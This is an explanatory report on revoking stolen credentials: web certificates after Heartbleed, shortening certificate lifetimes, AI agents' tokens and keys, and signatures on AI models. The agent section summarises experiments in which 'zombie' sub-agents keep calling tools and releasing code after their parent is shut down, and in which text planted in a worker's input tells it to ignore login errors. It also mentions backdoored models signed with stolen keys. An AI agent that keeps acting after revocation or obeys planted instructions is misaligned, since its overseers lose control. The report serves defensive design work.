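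Of every 1,000 sites in the second study, about 101 replaced their certificate. About 19 of those also revoked the old certificate, and about 14 reused the possibly stolen key in the new one, which made the replacement useless. Certificate authorities could have prevented some of these mistakes. The internet security company Netcraft described an authority that revoked a certificate because its key was compromised, then signed a new certificate for the same key. The authority could have rejected the request if it had kept a list of keys from revoked certificates.

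When Zhang and colleagues downloaded the revocation lists, 95% were less than a day old. Most authorities could therefore have published a revocation within a day of the request, so slow authorities were not the reason owners failed to revoke. Revocations fell every weekend, even in the weeks just after the announcement, which suggests that they depended on people being at work. Fees may also have discouraged some owners, since the authority StartCom issued certificates for free but charged to revoke them.

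Uncertainty probably mattered more. Durumeric and colleagues compared Heartbleed with a flaw found in 2008 that made keys generated on the Debian operating system easy to guess. Owners updated their software faster after Heartbleed but replaced their certificates more slowly. They knew the Debian flaw had made their keys bad, but after Heartbleed they knew only that somebody might have read them. The researchers found no sign of attacks before Heartbleed was made public in the network records they could examine, so some owners may have been right to think that nobody had their key, though they could not have known it at the time.

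In the month when 10.1% of the slower sites replaced their certificates, 73% of vulnerable servers received the software update. Updating feels sufficient because the flaw is gone and the site works. A reviewer checking whether an operator has recovered from a leak should therefore ask for evidence that the old credential no longer works and that the new one contains a different key.

Replacing or revoking a certificate does not protect data that visitors sent earlier. Someone who has recorded a site's encrypted traffic and later steals its key can decrypt those recordings, unless the connections used *forward secrecy*, which creates a temporary key for each session. In May 2014, only 44% of the connections in Durumeric and colleagues' sample used forward secrecy.

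### From live queries to shorter lifetimes

Since then the web has largely given up on live queries. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory (heise online, *Schedule published*). Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since an authority could store the queries it receives by accident or under a court order. The service was also a burden to run, with about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Firefox has used CRLite on all desktop computers since version 137 in April 2025, and Mozilla scheduled OCSP queries for ordinary certificates to end with version 142 that August.

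The Forum also chose to make certificates expire sooner. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed in April 2025 with votes from 25 authorities and all four participating browser makers, none against, and five authorities abstaining. The ballot's supporters argued that checking for revocation is unreliable at almost every stage, while browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. A browser needs only a clock to check an expiry date, so an attacker can't block the check by cutting off the network.

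*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the industry's steps toward shorter certificate lifetimes. Let's Encrypt is moving somewhat faster, on dates it announced in *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) and partly confirmed in *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

| From | Longest lifetime the Forum allows | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
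| Before March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

As of December 2026, the 200-day limit is in force, and a new Let's Encrypt certificate still lasts 90 days unless the site's owner chooses otherwise. The schedule has held so far. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, cut its certificate lifetimes to 199 days in February 2026 and will cut them to 99 days on 1 March 2027. In July 2026 the CA/Browser Forum (2026) proposed removing an outdated 398-day limit from its rules for a stricter class of certificate, so that those rules refer to the general schedule instead.

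Owners can already choose much shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt announced a six-day certificate, which lasts 160 hours, in January 2025 and made it generally available a year later. McPherrin (2026) recommends it in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* because many relying parties never learn of a revocation and remain exposed until the certificate expires.

### Calculating the exposure window

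How long a thief can use a stolen certificate depends on four periods:

- L is the lifetime the certificate has left when the thief takes the key.
- D is the time until the owner detects the theft and asks for a revocation.
- P is the time the authority then takes to publish it.
- R is the refresh interval, the longest time a relying party goes on using old revocation data.

A relying party that checks will accept the stolen certificate until the news has arrived or the certificate has expired, whichever happens sooner:

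exposure window = the smaller of L and D + P + R

The exposure window is L for a relying party that does not check for revocation, and for a browser that soft-fails while the attacker blocks its queries.

Suppose a thief takes the key on the day the authority issues the certificate. The owner notices three days later, the authority publishes the revocation a day after that, and browsers refresh their revocation data every four days. With a 90-day certificate, the thief can use the key for up to 3 + 1 + 4 = 8 days against browsers that check for revocation and for 90 days against browsers that don't. With a six-day certificate, the limit is six days against either kind, because the certificate expires before all the browsers that check have refreshed their data.

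If a browser refreshes its revocation data every 12 hours, as Firefox does with CRLite, R falls to half a day and the window for the 90-day certificate shrinks to 4.5 days. That is shorter than the six days a six-day lifetime guarantees by itself, but it depends on the owner noticing the theft. If that takes 30 days instead of three, the 90-day certificate is exposed for 35 days with the original four-day refresh, while the six-day certificate is still exposed for only six. Short lifetimes are therefore most valuable against thefts that nobody detects. Heartbleed, for example, had been in OpenSSL's releases for two years before it became public, and an owner whose key leaked early in that time had no way of knowing.

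The result is a worst case for each relying party, and an operator has to plan for the slowest party that matters. The formula also works for an agent's access token, where the times are usually minutes or hours instead of days.

### When the thief can renew

Expiry does not stop a thief who can also get the next certificate. Getting it is easiest when the owner renews without changing the key. A site sends its certificate to every visitor, so a thief who already has the key only needs to visit the site. Moving to six-day certificates does not help against such a thief if the owner keeps the old key. Zhang and colleagues found that before Heartbleed, up to 53% of new certificates contained the same key as the ones they replaced.

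Let's Encrypt issues a certificate to anyone who shows control of a domain, usually by placing a file on its web server or an entry in its DNS records. A thief who still controls either one can therefore get a certificate for a key of their own.

Someone who has copied the key to the owner's Let's Encrypt account may not need access to the server. After one successful check, Let's Encrypt lets the account request more certificates for that domain for 30 days without another check. It will reduce this period to 10 days in February 2027 and to seven hours in 2028. It has also been working on a method called DNS-PERSIST-01, in which a permanent entry in the domain's records allows renewals indefinitely. This would be safer in one respect, because the renewal software would no longer need access to the domain's records, but it would make the account key more useful to a thief.

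After a break-in, the owner has to remove the intruder, replace the account key and create a new key pair before relying on certificate expiry. The owner can also search Certificate Transparency logs for certificates for the domain that they never requested, each of which must be revoked separately.

### What short lifetimes cost

A site with short-lived certificates depends more on its certificate authority. Let's Encrypt advises owners to renew after about two-thirds of a certificate's lifetime. With a 90-day certificate, this leaves 30 days to fix a failed renewal. A six-day certificate leaves about 53 hours, so an outage at the authority over a long weekend could take the site offline. The site also has to renew about 82 times a year instead of about six.

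Failed renewals are expensive. *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from a report by DigiCert, which sells certificates and software for managing them and so has an interest in high estimates. But the problem is real, because an expired certificate shuts out legitimate visitors as well as thieves. According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, the Taiwanese authority TWCA, which abstained in the Forum's vote, warned that sites unable to automate their renewals might give up encryption altogether.

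The usual reply is that renewal should be automated. A program on the server can request and install each new certificate, and Let's Encrypt can now tell such programs when to renew. Let's Encrypt expects most site owners who already use them to notice no change when certificate lifetimes fall to 64 days in 2027. The exceptions are sites set to renew after a fixed period that is too long, such as 80 days, because their certificates will expire first. Let's Encrypt advises owners to check their scripts for such fixed periods and to set up alerts for failed renewals.

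Automation makes certificate lifetimes of 45 or 47 days manageable for most sites, but the case for six days is weaker. Let's Encrypt has no plans to make six-day certificates the default, because many of its users have not fully automated their renewals or are not comfortable with such a short lifetime. For an AI provider with engineers on call, six-day certificates are probably worthwhile on the servers that customers connect to, as long as a second certificate authority can issue them if the first one fails.

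Automation also helps in an emergency. The Forum's rules require authorities to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, including those with compromised keys, and the ballot's supporters conceded that many owners have never been ready to replace a certificate that quickly. An owner whose software replaces certificates every few days has already practised most of the steps. But the software must also create a new key each time, and the owner should check this before an emergency because some renewal programs reuse the old key by default.

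## Revoking an agent's keys and tokens

A website uses its certificate to prove its name and for little else. An agent may hold a dozen credentials, pass some of its authority to other agents, and go on working while its operator cancels them one by one. The operator therefore needs to do things in the right order:

1. Suspend the agent's registration, the record under which the organisation's systems know it, so that nothing issues it new credentials. Then stop its process.
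2. Revoke the tokens and keys it holds, at each service that issued them.
3. Revoke the authority it gave to other agents.
4. End its open sessions and cancel the jobs it has queued.
5. Retire the registration, or restore it with new credentials.

Suspension comes first because many agents hold a *refresh token*, a longer-lasting credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. If the operator revokes only the access token, an agent that has not been suspended can get another within seconds. Ending the sessions first would also fail, because an agent with a valid token can log in again. Sessions need their own step because some services check a token only when a session opens. If a stolen key is already running up charges, revoking it comes before all these steps.

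### Four states of a registration

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, propose that every registration should be in one of four states. Applied to a compromise, they work like this:

| State | Can the agent get new credentials? | Do services accept its existing ones? | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
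| Registered | Not yet | It has none | The operator activates it |
| Active | Yes | Yes | Suspension or retirement |
| Suspended | No | No, once they learn of the revocation | Restoration or retirement |
| Retired | No | No | Nothing, but the record remains |

Surapani and colleagues think several events should trigger revocation, including a leaked credential, a finished task, a change of prompt or model, poisoned memory and an unusual pattern of calls. Some of these triggers will be false alarms, so operators need a form of revocation they can reverse. An operator who can only delete the agent will probably wait for more evidence, which gives the attacker more time.

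South distinguishes revocation from *de-provisioning*, which permanently removes an agent's identity and all its permissions. Revoking a token ends the agent's current access, but if the agent is still registered and other systems still trust it, somebody may be able to use that registration to obtain a new token. To de-provision the agent, the organisation deletes its identity from the central login system and tells all connected services to remove it from their lists of permitted users. The organisation also has to transfer or shut down whatever the agent owned, such as storage or scheduled jobs. SCIM, a standard that companies already use to create and remove staff accounts across many services, has a delete command for this, but the extension that would cover agents is still a draft.

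South wants the agent and its entitlements purged, but Surapani and colleagues warn against treating revocation as deletion, because investigators need the records to establish who did what. An operator can satisfy both by deleting the live entry that services check and keeping a read-only copy elsewhere.

Whether to restore or retire an agent depends on what the intruder compromised. If a token leaked through a log and the agent itself is intact, new credentials are enough. If the intruder could have changed the agent, retirement is safer. Whether its replacement may keep the old name and reputation is a separate decision. None of this works for unregistered agents, which Surapani and colleagues call *shadow agents*, though an operator can revoke the key such an agent uses if it can identify that key.

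### What each mechanism can stop

Much like a web browser, a service can handle revocation by waiting for the credential to expire, asking the issuer whether it is still valid, or relying on the issuer to notify the service.

The most common method is to wait for the token to expire. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the usual lifetime of an OAuth access token as 15 to 60 minutes. With *token introspection*, the service sends the token to its issuer to check whether it is still active. The answer is current, but the call has to wait for it, and a service that stores answers to save time may keep accepting a token after it has been revoked. A *status list* is a string of bits, one per credential, and the issuer revokes a credential by flipping its bit. Services download the list and check the bit themselves, so they may be reading an old copy.

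The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Framework* lets an issuer push signed messages to subscribed services. One of its profiles, CAEP (Continuous Access Evaluation Profile), defines messages about sessions and credentials, such as a notice that a session is no longer valid. A related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets an OpenID provider instruct a service to end a particular account's session, which is the fourth step of the procedure.

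DPoP, an IETF standard, ties a token to a secret key, so a token copied from a log or an agent trace is useless without that key. It doesn't help if the thief also took the key, or if planted instructions have taken over the agent.

*Workload identity* systems give each running program its own identity, so nobody has to paste a password into its settings. In SPIFFE, the best-known such system, the program gets a short-lived identity document that renews automatically, typically every hour, according to Deochake. South points out that SPIFFE relies on controlling the machines where the program runs, so it does not extend easily to a partner's systems. An IETF working group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), is working on identities that extend easily to partners' systems.

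| Mechanism | What it stops | What gets past it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Use after expiry | Anything done before expiry, or by a thief who can renew | In wide use |
| Token introspection | The next call after revocation | Calls to services that don't ask, or that reuse old answers | IETF standard since 2015 |
| Bitstring Status List | Use after the next download | Calls checked against an old copy | W3C web standard since May 2025 |
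| Shared Signals and CAEP | Use after the message arrives | Calls to services that have not subscribed | Final specifications since 2025 |
| DPoP | Use of a copied token without its key | A thief with the key, or a hijacked agent | IETF standard since 2023 |
| SPIFFE identity | Use after expiry, usually within an hour | Anything done before expiry | In use inside companies' own infrastructure |
| WIMSE for agents | Depends on the mechanisms it combines | Depends on them too | IETF draft |
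| Agent Authenticator | Copying of the key | An attacker who controls the machine | A design that nobody has built |

Many agents use none of these. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an Astrix Security study of 5,205 open-source servers for MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools). About 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are rough, because Astrix sells products for securing such credentials and open-source servers may differ from the ones companies run. Operators usually have to revoke static keys by hand.

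### Keys that a thief cannot copy

Ganesan proposes keeping an agent's keys in a security chip. A separate program, the authenticator, has the chip create one key for each combination of agent and service. The agent can ask for a signature but never sees a key. A person must first sign a *mandate* with a passkey, the credential on a phone or laptop that replaces a password. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and the date its permission ends.

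When the company's login system revokes the agent, it sends the authenticator a Shared Signals message to destroy the keys. Access tokens in this design are bound to the agent's keys with DPoP, so destroying the keys should also disable the tokens the agent already has. Each signature contains a counter that must increase every time. If someone managed to clone a key, the service would eventually receive a counter value that had not increased and would revoke the credential. By then, whoever held the cloned key may have made many successful calls, and the revocation also locks out the genuine agent.

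Ganesan has not implemented the design and reports no measurements. The chip prevents the key from being copied, but ordinary desktop systems cannot reliably prove which program asked for a signature, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the software check meant to identify it. Such an attacker could use the agent's identity for as long as they controlled the machine. The operator would know that this access ended when the machine went offline, whereas a copied key file could still be in use elsewhere.

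### Sub-agents that outlast their parent

Stopping an agent does not stop the agents it has started. In Deochake's example, a coding agent starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software and gives each one a token that lasts an hour. Partway through, the parent begins to write insecure code, and the operator shuts it down. The sub-agents keep changing and releasing code until their tokens expire. Deochake calls them *zombie agents*, and the *zombie window* is the longest time any of them can still log in after the operator revokes the parent.

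The proposed remedy is a *heartbeat*, a short signed message that the parent produces at a regular interval:

1. The parent divides time into numbered intervals of, say, ten seconds. In each interval it signs the current number and sends the result to its sub-agents.
2. To use a service, a sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to its request and signs the whole with its own key, including a random number that the service has just supplied.
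3. The service compares the heartbeat's number with its own clock and refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old.
4. The service then checks both signatures, and checks that the sub-agent's credential names this parent.

Once the parent stops, there are no new heartbeats and the last one soon becomes too old. Nobody has to send a revocation message, and the service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. If h is the interval, W the greatest age the service allows and e the error between the clocks, then:

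zombie window ≤ W + h + e

With a 10-second interval and a maximum age of 30 seconds, the limit is 40 seconds plus the clock error. The extra 10 seconds arise because the service counts age in whole intervals, so it accepts heartbeats from four intervals: the current one and the three before it.

Deochake first tested the timing without any AI. The measured window was 39.2 seconds at these settings, and 7.8 seconds with a two-second interval and a limit of eight. The tests with real agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, for software tasks in a closed environment:

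| Test | With ordinary one-hour tokens or other defences | With heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Five workers go on calling tools after their parent is killed | 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, with 3,555 seconds of token life left | 48 calls in 11.9 seconds, then none |
| Text planted in a worker's input tells it to ignore login errors | 20 calls after revocation, with only a content filter to stop it | 10 attempts, all refused |
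| A thief copies a sub-agent's key and latest heartbeat | Access for up to an hour | Access ends 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation |
| The top agent of 49, on four levels, is killed | Not tested | The other 48 lose access within 16 seconds |

In the first test, the workers called tools about four times a second under both systems. At that rate they would make roughly 14,000 calls over a full hour, so 48 calls is a large improvement, but it is still enough to release bad code several times. The clean result in the second row covers only attempts made after the window had closed.

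Deochake's figure of a window 90 times shorter compares 40 seconds with one-hour tokens that no service checks with the issuer. The window is 7.5 times shorter than with five-minute tokens. There is no improvement over a service that introspects every token, as long as the network works, because such a service refuses the first call after revocation. When the issuer is unreachable, a service that uses introspection can either refuse agents or let them through, which is like soft fail in browsers. Deochake says that introspection lets them through, but that is true only of some services. Heartbeats are most useful where the connection to the issuer is unreliable or where checking each token with the issuer takes too long.

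Heartbeats can also cut off honest sub-agents, which lose access if none arrive for about 40 seconds. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of messages, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. Sending three heartbeats in advance cut this to 0.01%. A service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow will accept requests from zombies for 70 seconds instead of 40.

The scheme's most serious gap for someone recovering from a leak is that a thief who has the parent's heartbeat key can produce heartbeats indefinitely. The operator then has to notify every service by the ordinary methods. Deochake proposes keeping that key in secure hardware. The scheme works well for its main purpose, which is handling an agent that misbehaves while its operator still controls its keys.

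Removing a single sub-agent is also difficult. Deochake suggests that the parent stop sending it heartbeats, but in the algorithm as written, every sub-agent receives the same heartbeat, and each request contains a copy. A thief with one sub-agent's key could therefore use a heartbeat taken from another sub-agent. Until the parent issues a separate heartbeat to each sub-agent, an operator who suspects theft should stop the parent or have services block the stolen credential by name.

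*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits the scheme with establishing revocation that cascades down a hierarchy, given its assumptions about timing and keys. Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, ran the tests at small scale on one workstation.

### Sub-agents with more than one parent

Cascading revocation assumes each agent has one parent. Suppose a search agent works for both a billing agent and a support agent, and only the billing agent is compromised. Revoking everything below the billing agent would also take the search agent away from the support agent.

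*VERA* (2026) proposes revoking the link between two agents instead. A sub-agent keeps working if another valid chain of delegation still connects it to a legitimate source of authority. This complicates simultaneous revocations. Cutting only the billing link or only the support link leaves the search agent active, but cutting both must stop it. A program that works out each revocation separately and combines the results will therefore fail to stop the search agent.

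Preserving the search agent's link to support is right when a contract ends or a task finishes. It is riskier after a compromise, because the billing agent may have passed harmful instructions to the search agent before anyone noticed. It would be prudent to suspend the search agent and inspect it before restoring the link.

How an agent delegates authority also determines whether anyone can revoke it. With OAuth's token exchange, the parent asks the issuer for a narrower token for each sub-agent, so the issuer has a record of every token and can cancel any of them. Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits instead let the parent narrow its own token and pass it on without contacting anyone. This is faster, but the issuer may not know that the new token exists. South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved. An operator who expects to need the third step of the procedure should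 choose token exchange or have each agent log the tokens it hands out.

### Checking every call or accepting a delay

Revocation is quickest when services ask the issuer about each call, but this causes the same delays and outages as live queries on the web. Tokens that services can check on their own avoid those problems but are slower to revoke. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revoking a token of this kind as "extremely hard or even impossible".

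The same proposal discusses a middle option, in which tokens last five minutes and are checked for revocation at each renewal. Revoking a single agent's access then takes at most five minutes, but the delay can grow with delegation. If each agent in a chain learns of a revocation only when it renews its token from the agent above, the revocation could take 20 minutes to pass through four levels.

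Five minutes is also long enough for almost 1,200 calls at the pace of Deochake's five workers. South therefore suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, as well as how long it lasts. A token good for 20 calls limits the damage to 20 calls even if the revocation never arrives. The agent also has to request new tokens more often, which gives the issuer more chances to refuse.

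A service can reasonably check with the issuer that a credential is still valid before each payment, deletion or software release, but rely on a recent check when an agent reads a public document. The added delay matters little for payments, deletions and releases, because they are rarer and a mistake does far more harm than waiting a fraction of a second.

### The compromise window

Even perfect revocation checking can't help until somebody revokes the key. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a specification for approving agents' actions across organisations, describes the period before that. A thief who obtains an organisation's signing key can issue permissions and log entries until the organisation revokes it. Nobody can tell these from genuine ones, because they carry the correct signature and a relying party can see only the signature.

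Each relying party remains exposed until it observes the revocation, as in the exposure-window formula for web certificates. Under Fernandez's rules, it then rejects everything signed with the key, regardless of when it was signed. This invalidates legitimate permissions as well as forged ones, so the organisation must reissue the legitimate ones.

Suppose a thief steals a bank's key at 9:00 a.m., the bank revokes it at 11:00, and a partner learns of the revocation at 11:20. If the thief has ordered 30 payments by then, the partner will refuse any more, but the revocation won't reverse those 30. Someone has to review every payment from those two hours and 20 minutes, check with the people who supposedly ordered them, and try to recover the stolen money. Emails an agent has sent and data it has read need the same review, but nobody can recover them.

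The protocol's audit log helps only partly with this review. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so an intruder who changes an old entry breaks the chain after it. But an intruder with the signing key can add false entries at the end, and could sign a rewritten chain if nobody else holds a copy. Ganesan's design handles this better. It gives every service the latest hash of the log with each request and periodically registers hashes with an outside service, so investigators can tell which entries existed before the theft.

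Fernandez also distinguishes between routine and emergency rotation of an organisation's key. In a routine rotation, relying parties accept both the old and the new key for up to seven days, so that nothing breaks. In an emergency rotation, there is no overlap. If an operator follows the routine procedure after a theft, the thief can keep using the stolen key for up to another week.

Revocation depends on an authority that can announce it. If that authority is offline or the thief controls it, the stolen key keeps working. Agents further down a chain cannot solve this because a sub-agent cannot revoke its parent.

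### Claims of instant revocation

Several proposals are meant to make revocation faster, and some can do so within limits. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that revoking a key "take effect immediately on all endpoints". This is achievable because agents can reach the data only through one gateway, which looks up the key on every call. But the gateway protects only the application behind it. If the agent also had keys for a cloud account and an email service, those keys would still work after its OpenPort key was revoked.

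Immediate revocation does not shorten the compromise window that precedes it. Another part of Zhu and colleagues' design handles that problem better. By default, an agent's request to change something becomes a draft for a person to approve. If the operator discovers a theft while forged requests are still waiting, it can reject them before they change anything. The drawback is that a person has to read the drafts.

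*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" under which revoking an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Legally, the revocation could take effect at once, and it may well settle who pays for what a sub-agent does afterwards. But a service that has not been notified of the revocation will still accept the sub-agent's token. The proposal would enforce the switch partly through NVIDIA hardware that, according to the company, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. This applies only to agents on the monitored machines, so it would not stop a sub-agent running at another company.

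Raskar and colleagues set a target of sub-second revocation for their agent index, but this has the same limit. An index can change its own entry in under a second, but the change has no effect until the services that rely on the index check it again.

### Progress at NIST and the IETF

Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST (2026) took comments on its February concept paper until 2 April. In it, Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other things, whether an agent's identifying information should be fixed or last only for a task. The answer would change the recovery procedure considerably, because an identity that ends with each task doesn't need to be retired separately. NCCoE has since opened an online resource hub and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It hasn't yet published a draft description of its planned project, so a practical guide probably won't appear soon.

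The IETF has moved a little further, and its WIMSE working group has adopted a draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 a working-group draft called AIMS (AI Identity Management System) replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard. The July version (IETF, 2026) sets out how to use existing standards for agents and where they fall short.

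According to a summary by API Evangelist, the draft says that participants may subscribe to Shared Signals and must stop using stored tokens once a revocation arrives. Subscribing is optional, though, and a service that doesn't subscribe won't receive revocations. An organisation that wants quick revocation from its partners should require the subscription in its contracts.

Other drafts have less standing. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) would have agents sign every request with their own key, eliminating tokens that work for whoever holds them. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) discusses how to give agents independent workload identities. Both are proposals by individuals. The Global Token Revocation draft would shorten the second step of the procedure by letting a login provider cancel all of an account's tokens at a service with one request. It was also still unfinished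 in October, when *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cited version 06.

### How fast organisations revoke

There appears to be no survey of how quickly organisations revoke agents' credentials after a compromise. The nearest figures come from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. Ganesan quotes its count of 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were still valid. This is weak evidence about speed, because it shows that some owners had not revoked publicly readable keys but not how long those keys had been public. The other 91% were not necessarily revoked promptly, since some may have expired and others may never have worked.

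An operator can measure how quickly revocation takes effect by creating a test agent with one sub-agent, giving them the same kinds of credentials as the real ones, and having both call every connected service once a second. After revoking the parent, the operator records the last successful call at each service. The longest delay is the one to plan for, and a service that never refuses the calls is probably not checking for revocation at all. Repeating the test with the issuer disconnected shows which services still accept calls when they cannot check with the issuer.

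## Revoking the signature on a model

A service checks an agent's token repeatedly, so a revocation can take effect at the next call. But someone who downloads a model may check its signature once and then run the model for years. If the provider revokes the signature a month after the download, that user won't find out unless something makes them check again.

### Signing and checking a model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

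1. The provider's program computes a hash of every file that belongs to the model, including the weights and the configuration files.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. The user's program checks the signature, computes the hashes of the downloaded files again and compares them with the manifest.

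One signature covers the whole collection. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains that separate hashes also save time with large models. A computer can calculate many of them at once, and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

The user also has to decide whose signature to expect. Anyone can make a valid signature with a key of their own, so a program that accepts every valid signature offers no protection against impostors. OMS supports several kinds of key, and the choice determines what the provider can do after a theft:

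| Signed with | What the user trusts | How trust ends after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate from a certificate authority | The authority | The authority revokes the certificate, and users' programs have to check for this |
| A certificate the provider signed itself | That certificate | Each user removes it |
| A key without a certificate | That key | Each user removes it |
| Sigstore, a free signing service | A named login account, and Sigstore | Each user stops accepting the account, or blocks particular models |

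NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which, according to CoSAI, made NGC the first major model hub to do so. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, also names Google's Kaggle as an adopter. There appear to be no public figures from late 2026 on how many models carry a signature or how many users check one.

### Stolen keys, bad models and stolen copies

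A thief with the provider's signing key can sign a fake model, such as one with a hidden backdoor, and users' programs will accept it as genuine. To stop this, the provider has to get those programs to reject what the thief signed.

A provider can also sign a model properly and discover later that it is bad, perhaps because somebody tampered with the training data. In that case the key is safe, and revoking it would void the signatures on all the provider's good models. The provider should instead publish the bad model's hash so that users can refuse that one model.

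In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders altered the software before the company signed it in the usual way. CoSAI's paper mistakenly cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key. Replacing the key would not have helped, because the company would have signed the altered software with the new one too.

Gutmann (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, also separates a bad file from a compromised key, and complains that open-source developers lack agreed ways to handle either. In a later message, Gutmann adds the *rollback attack*, in which an attacker gives users an old version of a program that has a known flaw but still has a valid signature. The same could happen with a model that the provider has replaced because it was unsafe. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering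 a model is therefore true only in the narrow sense that the distributor cannot change the files unnoticed, since it can still offer the wrong version.

A signature does not prevent the use of stolen weights, because an exact copy has the same hashes and passes the check. CoSAI lists the protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, but its reasoning is that nobody can pass off their own model as the work of a provider that signs all its models. This protects the provider's name but does not make the weights harder to copy. If only the weights were stolen, the provider should normally leave the signature in place, since honest users still need it.

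### Choosing the date

Expiry limits the damage from a stolen web certificate, but it works less well for files, because people keep installing programs and models long after their certificates expire. Windows publishers therefore add a *trusted timestamp* to their signatures. They send a hash to a *timestamping authority*, which adds the current time and signs the result. The timestamp proves that the signature existed before the certificate expired, so Windows accepts the signature indefinitely. Windows also accepts a thief's signature indefinitely if the thief gets it timestamped before the certificate expires.

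When an authority revokes a code-signing certificate, it also sets the date from which the revocation applies. Windows rejects files signed after that date and still accepts files with an earlier timestamp. Suppose a provider receives a certificate on 1 January, a thief copies its key on 10 May, and the provider discovers the theft on 1 August:

| Signed | Revoked from 1 January | Revoked from 10 May | Revoked from 1 August |
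|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine model A, 1 March | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Thief's false model, 20 May | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Genuine model B, 15 June | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

*Hard revocation* takes effect from the day of issue. It stops every forgery but also voids every genuine signature. *Soft revocation* takes effect from a later date, which preserves older genuine signatures but leaves forgeries valid if the date is too late. Even with the correct date, the provider has to sign model B again. The provider often doesn't know the correct date, because copying a key leaves no mark on it.

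### Evidence from Windows software

In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras identified 111 certificates that had produced correct signatures on malicious Windows programs. Authorities had revoked only 27 of them, and for seven of those they had set the revocation date after the malware's timestamp, so its signature remained valid. In the case of the Stuxnet worm, which was signed with stolen keys, the authority revoked one certificate from the date of the malware's signature. This blocked the worm's file but also invalidated the legitimate programs that the certificate's owner had signed later.

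Publishers often did not know that thieves were using their keys. The researchers wrote to 23 publishers whose keys had probably been stolen, and five of the eight that replied had been unaware of the abuse. A publisher has no list of the files that carry its signature, whereas the owner of a web certificate can at least search the internet for impostors.

A year later, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, studied the whole revocation process using 145,582 code-signing certificates. For 254 certificates with known malware, the time from first detection of the malware to publication of the revocation averaged 171.4 days. The median was 38 days, but a few cases took years and raised the average. Industry rules gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after a report.

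Of 5,410 revoked certificates, 82.8% had a soft revocation date. For 132 of these, the date was later than the certificate's expiry date, so the revocation had no effect on any timestamped file. The researchers could compare 891 of the soft revocation dates with actual malware and found that 45 were too late, by up to 1,019 days, which left 250 malicious files valid. The paper's summary gives higher totals, 62 certificates and 402 files, without explaining the difference. The error rate of about 5% is lower than the earlier study's seven in 27, but both are minimums because nobody has a complete collection of signed malware.

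Publishing the revocation caused further trouble. Kim and colleagues found 788 certificates that contained no address where a computer could check for revocation. Authorities had also removed 278 certificates from their revocation lists, at least partly because one authority's system deleted entries when certificates expired. That does little harm on the web, but a timestamped file stays valid after its certificate expires, so removing the entry can make the malware acceptable again. Windows usually ran a program if it could not check whether the program's certificate had been revoked, much as browsers do.

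The problem has persisted. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, found 11,797 certificates that had signed malware. Authorities had revoked 17.56% of them. Among 1,354 revoked certificates with timestamped malicious files, 322 had a revocation date that was too late, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. Authorities had used hard revocation for 69.5% of the 1,354, far above the 17.2% in the 2018 study, though the older sample covered revocations for any reason.

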